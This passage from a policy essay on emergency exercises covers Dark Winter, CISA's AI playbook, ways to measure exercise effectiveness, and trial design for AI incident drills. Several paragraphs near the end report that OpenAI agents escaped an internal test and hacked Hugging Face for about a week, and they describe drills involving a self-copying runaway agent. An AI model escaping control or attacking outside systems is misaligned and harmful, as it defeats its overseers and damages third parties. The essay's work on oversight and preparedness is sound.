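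Improvement plans work better for specific fixes than for changes to a response plan's main assumptions. "Add the number by 1 March" has an obvious owner and a deadline, but a duty officer can't decide that the government should stop relying on developers. After Cygnus, for example, officials matched all 22 lessons to programmes but left in place the assumption that a government could only manage a pandemic's effects. An organiser could list the response plan's main assumptions in a separate part of the after-action report and send each to someone senior enough to change it.

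Questioning assumptions has drawbacks too. The planners of FEMA's 2009 exercise noticed that earlier national exercises had dealt almost entirely with response and law enforcement, and hardly at all with prevention, so they focused on prevention instead. This was sensible double-loop learning about the exercise programme, but it meant that most of the fixes from 2007 were not retested in 2009. Some assumptions are also right. If a ministry is going to spend six months debating its whole approach to AI companies, it should still add the phone number before the debate starts.

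### Did Dark Winter change smallpox policy?

In June 2001, the players in Dark Winter faced a smallpox attack with about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole United States. By the end of November, the government had ordered enough vaccine that, with its existing stocks, it could expect to vaccinate roughly every American. People often cite the exercise as a reason for the order, and the timing makes that look plausible.

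But the government had started buying new smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter. In September 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered 40 million doses, with the first deliveries due in 2004. Dark Winter led to congressional hearings in the summer of 2001, but only after the 11 September attacks and that autumn's anthrax letters did the government place a much larger order. In November it signed a $428 million contract for another 155 million doses, to be delivered by the end of 2002.

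The attacks explain the size and urgency of that contract much better than the exercise does, but they don't fully explain why the government bought smallpox vaccine, which gives no protection against anthrax. Dark Winter may have influenced that choice. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, has described briefing Vice-President Dick Cheney about it on 20 September 2001, about two weeks before doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case. An official who had just heard about the exercise would probably have found it easy to imagine smallpox as the next attack.

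American officials had other reasons to think of smallpox. The Soviet Union had produced the virus as a weapon, they suspected that other states had kept samples, and they could quickly enlarge the vaccine order under the earlier contract. The attacks would probably have led the government to buy much more vaccine even without Dark Winter, and the order might well have stayed near 40 million doses if they hadn't happened. The exercise therefore deserves some credit for directing attention to smallpox, but little for the larger vaccine purchase.

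The influence may not have been entirely good, either. The scenario assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, which several specialists thought too high. The government also had trouble using the vaccine it bought. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox, but fewer than 40,000 volunteered. Many others were unwilling to risk the side effects when nobody had the disease.

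### CISA's AI playbook

CISA's playbook is more clearly connected to an exercise. When CISA ran its first AI exercise in June 2024, it said the lessons would go into a playbook for AI security incidents. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice for water utilities, gave the end of the year as the publication date. CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025, two weeks late.

The playbook is a voluntary guide to sharing information. It advises companies that develop, supply or use AI on how to report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what CISA may do with the reports. It isn't a plan for containing an attack or stopping a runaway agent. CISA said that about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises and shaped the document.

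CISA was already planning the playbook when it held the first exercise, so the exercises weren't the reason it exists, but they may have improved its contents. The announcement says the scenarios helped "refine" the playbook but doesn't name a passage that changed. CISA could show whether they improved it by publishing the draft it tested in the second exercise alongside the final version.

CISA also promised to update the playbook regularly, but in July 2025 a contract lapsed at the unit responsible for it, and the unit's contract support staff fell from more than 100 to 10, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and helped manage relations with other agencies. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook was published, CISA's page on the exercises still described it as something the agency planned to write.

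By May 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and hadn't replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with. The first exercise had helped companies learn who to contact, so part of its benefit seems to have disappeared within two years.

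None of these accounts mentions a revision of the playbook or its use in a real incident. Companies may have used it without saying so publicly, since they often report security problems in confidence. CISA could test whether it still works by asking ten of the original companies to report a mock incident one evening and timing how long each report takes to reach someone who can act on it.

Anyone following the playbook might now call the wrong agency. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may yet recover its role. As it rebuilds, it has a yearlong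 schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), and that review could sensibly include the playbook.

### Have the newer AI exercises changed anything?

The public accounts of the main AI exercises of 2025 and 2026 don't document any resulting policy, budget or institution. RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and FlowGPT set out what players needed, and NTI's report on the Munich exercise makes recommendations. It may be too early to expect more, especially from FlowGPT, whose findings RAND published only in July 2026. Officials may also have changed confidential plans or budgets.

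A government may adopt a policy that an exercise's players wanted without having been influenced by the exercise. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to coordinate with technology companies, and a year after RAND published its findings, the president announced the Super Intelligence Force to do that. But the White House had also spent months responding to Anthropic's Mythos model, which gave it a reason to act with or without the exercise. To credit the exercise, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a memo citing it or an unusual feature of the task force that first came up in play.

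Governments can leave evidence that an exercise led to a change, as the UK did when its 2026 pandemic strategy credited Exercise Pegasus. A ministry that changes an AI emergency plan after a tabletop exercise could do the same in one sentence, even if the plan stays secret.

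## How could we find out whether an AI exercise works?

If a ministry changes its plan after an exercise, that shows the exercise had an effect. To find out whether the ministry also responds better, evaluators have to define a better response in terms an observer can record, then compare teams that did the exercise with teams that didn't. Current practice falls well short of this. For example, *EduSOC* (2026) surveyed 50 students before and after a 90-minute cybersecurity simulation with AI responders, but didn't test them later.

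### Four things to measure

| Measure | What an evaluator could record | How an unprepared team could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify the right agency | Minutes from the first alert until someone on duty there has the report | Report everything to everybody |
| Correct use of the shutdown procedure | Steps completed on a test cluster, and copies still running after 30 minutes | Switch off everything, including systems the wards need |
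| Quality of attribution | The probability the team gives each possible culprit at fixed times | Make a confident guess and be lucky |
| Share of gaps closed after six months | Faults that remain when an outside inspector checks | Find only two easy gaps and fix both |

Even the right agency is hard to define. In California, a developer normally reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but it must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours to an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, according to CounselStack's copy of the law. New York will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing.

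The law may not always require a report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. A state emergency official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An evaluator who marked a team down for not telling the state about a similar incident might be wrong about the law. Planners should agree with a lawyer beforehand on whether the team would have to report the incident in the exercise. They could also time how long the team takes to warn the victim, which is useful whatever the law requires.

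Evaluators can score attribution with the Brier score from forecasting. For each suspect, they take the probability the team assigned, subtract 1 if that suspect is guilty or 0 if not, and square the result. They then add up the squares, so a perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores 2. Suppose a team gives a criminal 60%, a runaway agent 30% and a careless employee 10%, and the culprit is the agent. The team scores 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86. It would have done better by admitting ignorance and giving each suspect one-third, which scores 0.67. A team can still make a lucky guess in one scenario, so evaluators should average scores across several.

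The share of faults fixed is a poor way to compare teams, because a team that finds 20 faults and fixes 15 scores lower than one that finds two and fixes both. Teams that never did the exercise may also have no list of faults. An inspector could visit every team after six months and use the same checklist to count the remaining faults.

### What organisers already advise

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies for advice on running better exercises. It recommends choosing one main aim early, because that aim should determine the scenario, the facilitator's role and the evaluation. Most of the exercises it reviewed, however, had several aims.

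They advise making scenarios detailed and plausible, with realistic timing, some ambiguity and perhaps the names of real people and organisations. Organisers should list the decisions in the scenario and invite the people who would make them. Junior staff may be afraid to make mistakes in front of their superiors, so one study suggests seating people in small groups of similar rank that later share their conclusions. Another study found that such groups can't answer some questions.

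Facilitators need to know the subject and train well in advance. They should ask for specific decisions at specific times, such as whether to close schools now. In the hospital incident, "Do we cut off the agent now?" would be better than "How would you contain it?" Organisers should debrief participants immediately afterwards and again a few weeks later, and send them a report. They can also survey participants later about what they have changed at work.

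This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only six of the 15 studies gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Only two satisfied all of them, one of which was the paediatric video exercise with follow-up surveys after one and six months. Fourteen studies were descriptive and the other was a review, so much of the advice is organisers' reflections on their own exercises. None was a trial that compared, say, real names with invented ones.

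Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, concentrate on measurement. They drew on more than 70 exercises they had run and a panel of 61 practitioners, and identified four things that affect whether a score means anything:

- **Purpose.** Comparing agencies requires standard measures, while improving one agency requires details about its particular problems.
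- **Exercise.** If senior people or important agencies are absent, the players make decisions they wouldn't normally make and guess what the others could do.
- **Unit.** Evaluators usually watch individuals but draw conclusions about organisations. An engineer may cancel an agent's passwords in two minutes, but the company may still be helpless on her day off.
- **Instrument.** The scoring form should combine a checklist, ratings and open questions, and give consistent results.

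The framework doesn't cover whether a good score predicts a good response to a real emergency. Savoia and colleagues explain that researchers have little data because agencies rarely use the same measures and fear public criticism if they share results.

### Testing people who haven't had time to prepare

Staff who know when a drill is coming can reread the plan beforehand. *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness* (Waxman, Chan and colleagues, 2017) describes an unannounced 75-minute exercise piloted at nine US hospitals. Outside assessors walk into the emergency department and announce that a bomb has gone off nearby. Every 15 minutes they hand over a list of new casualties. Staff can free a bed only by naming the exact place in the hospital where its current patient would go, so the assessors can count the available beds throughout the exercise.

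Staff know from the start that they're in an exercise, but they haven't had time to prepare. In the pilots, emergency departments and hospital command centres almost always had trouble keeping each other informed. The exercise can involve as few as two emergency staff, which limits disruption but makes the result depend heavily on who is on duty.

New York's health department has used a more realistic method, in which actors pretend to be patients. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 such drills in 49 emergency departments, with actors simulating symptoms of measles or MERS. Staff masked and isolated the actor in 78% of drills. The typical times to masking and isolation became the basis for later targets of one minute and ten minutes, respectively.

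In the first half of 2026, the department and its partners ran 73 drills, some outside the city, in which an actor played a patient who hadn't travelled but had caught bird flu from a duck in Central Park. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff asked about travel in 80% of the drills, but on arrival they asked only 10% of the actors about sick or dead animals. Many staff had apparently learned to look for diseases from abroad, so a test that repeated the old scenario would have missed the problem.

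Emergency departments masked and isolated the actor in 55% of the 2026 drills, but the hospitals and the disease had changed, so this doesn't prove that the departments had become worse. Across all the facilities, staff notified the health department in about half of the drills. A test can also be too easy to show improvement. Ali and Williams (2019) report in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* that 49 of 50 drills at New York community health centres succeeded, so a better training programme could hardly have raised the rate.

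An AI company could run something similar on a randomly chosen night. An assessor would phone the on-call engineer, say that a drill had started and give her access to a test cluster where an agent was copying itself. One senior manager and the agency that receives reports would know about the drill in advance, so nobody would mistake it for a real escape.

### A trial, step by step

Surprise drills measure how well a team responds, but a trial is needed to find out whether an exercise made the difference. It could work like this:

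1. Researchers recruit teams that might face an AI incident, such as hospital managers and their IT staff. They publish the scoring rules and the main target before the trial starts. For example, the target might be to reach someone who can order a shutdown, and warn the right agency, within 45 minutes.
2. A computer assigns each team at random to a three-hour exercise, a three-hour briefing or an exercise after the trial ends. Every team receives the same written plan.
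3. Six months later, every team faces a surprise drill on a new scenario. If the exercise was about a runaway bed-management agent, the drill might involve a criminal who has taken over an agent that orders medicines. The teams would need the same skills but couldn't repeat remembered answers.
4. Assessors who don't know which team was in which group score recordings of the drill, after someone has removed any mention of the earlier training. Two assessors score some of the same recordings separately to check that they agree.
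5. Researchers compare the groups as the computer assigned them, including teams that missed part of their training. Otherwise the busiest or least interested teams might drop out of one group and make it look better.

Comparing the exercise teams with the briefing group shows whether playing through a crisis teaches more than hearing about it for the same length of time, and comparing them with the teams that wait shows whether the exercise is better than doing nothing extra. The Bangkok triage trial had neither comparison group. Teams will know what training they received, so some may try harder, but they won't know when the drill is coming.

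### Why the trial needs so many teams

Suppose 40% of teams would meet the target after a briefing and 60% after an exercise. The number of teams needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.6. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the exercise makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94.1, so each group needs 95 teams.

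At 95 teams per group, the trial would need 190 teams for two groups and 285 for all three. With ten people in each team, the full trial would involve 2,850 people. Each team counts as one result because its members share the same facilitator, discussion and decision. If a fifth of the teams dropped out before the drill, researchers would have to start with 119 in each group. If the exercise raised the success rate only to 50%, they would need 385 in each group.

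Recording exact times would help, because a team that took 46 minutes would no longer count the same as one that took three hours. If the times follow a bell curve, a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of teams meeting the deadline equals a shift of about half a standard deviation, which researchers could detect with about 62 teams in each group.

Even so, senior officials can't take part on this scale. A government has only one cabinet, and the United Nations has 193 member states, so a two-group trial of national crisis committees would need almost every government in the world. Ministers also change jobs, and few would agree to be assigned at random to a briefing or an exercise. With ten teams in each group, a trial would have at best about a one in seven chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 60%.

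Past programmes were also much smaller. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 tabletop exercises with US health departments between 2003 and 2006. At that pace, running 95 would take about 12 years. RAND had run Robot Insurgency only four times when it published its findings.

Researchers could recruit hospital managers, company security teams and local emergency planners instead. The results would probably apply to officials for skills such as following a shutdown procedure or finding the right contact. They would be less useful for judging whether exercises help ministers make better decisions about war or diplomacy.

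### What to do with fewer teams

In a staggered design, every team gets the exercise and a lottery decides when. Suppose 24 teams form four groups of six, one group does the exercise each quarter, and all 24 face a surprise drill at the end of each quarter. After the first quarter, evaluators can compare six trained teams with 18 untrained ones, and after the third, 18 trained teams with six untrained ones. Comparing teams on the same date is important because AI systems, and people's experience with them, can change a lot within a year. Organisations may also find it easier to agree to a delay than to miss the exercise. But each drill also gives the untrained teams practice, which can hide some of the exercise's benefit.

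Organisers could also build a trial into an exercise they already plan to hold. *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research* (Hunter, Yang and colleagues, 2012) describes adding a research survey to a statewide exercise programme in California. Before the UK's next national exercise, organisers could use a lottery to send half of the 42 local resilience forums to a preparatory tabletop. With 21 forums in each group, evaluators could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 40% to about 80%, but the lottery would cost almost nothing.

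Repeated drills provide more information from each team, but four drills with one team provide less than one drill with each of four teams. If the correlation between a team's results is 0.5, four drills with that team provide as much information as 1.6 drills with different teams. About 60 teams in each group, drilled four times each, could then replace 95 teams drilled once. Repetition also makes the result depend less on who was on duty.

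Governments could eventually run such drills on AI companies. California's expert advisers have recommended that developers prepare verified shutdown protocols and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those recommendations become law, officials could send each developer a mock order on a random date and time its response on a test system.

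Minor real incidents can provide evidence that no drill can. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) recounts Reuters' finding that OpenAI's agent had been free for about a week before the company noticed. OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). A drill that begins after the problem has been detected would miss both failures, so some drills should begin with a faint warning and measure how long people take to notice it.

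More incidents will probably follow, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues predict in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Researchers could measure the time from an agent's first forbidden action to its discovery, and from discovery to containment. They shouldn't rely on a count of incidents alone, because a company that monitors its agents well will find more. If a lottery had decided which companies, or which teams within one company, did an exercise first, differences in discovery and containment times would be evidence about whether the exercise works.

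Researchers would need access to the records, which companies and governments often keep private. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. Incident reports sent to California are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual report on these incidents, due on 1 January 2027, could include detection and containment times without naming the companies.
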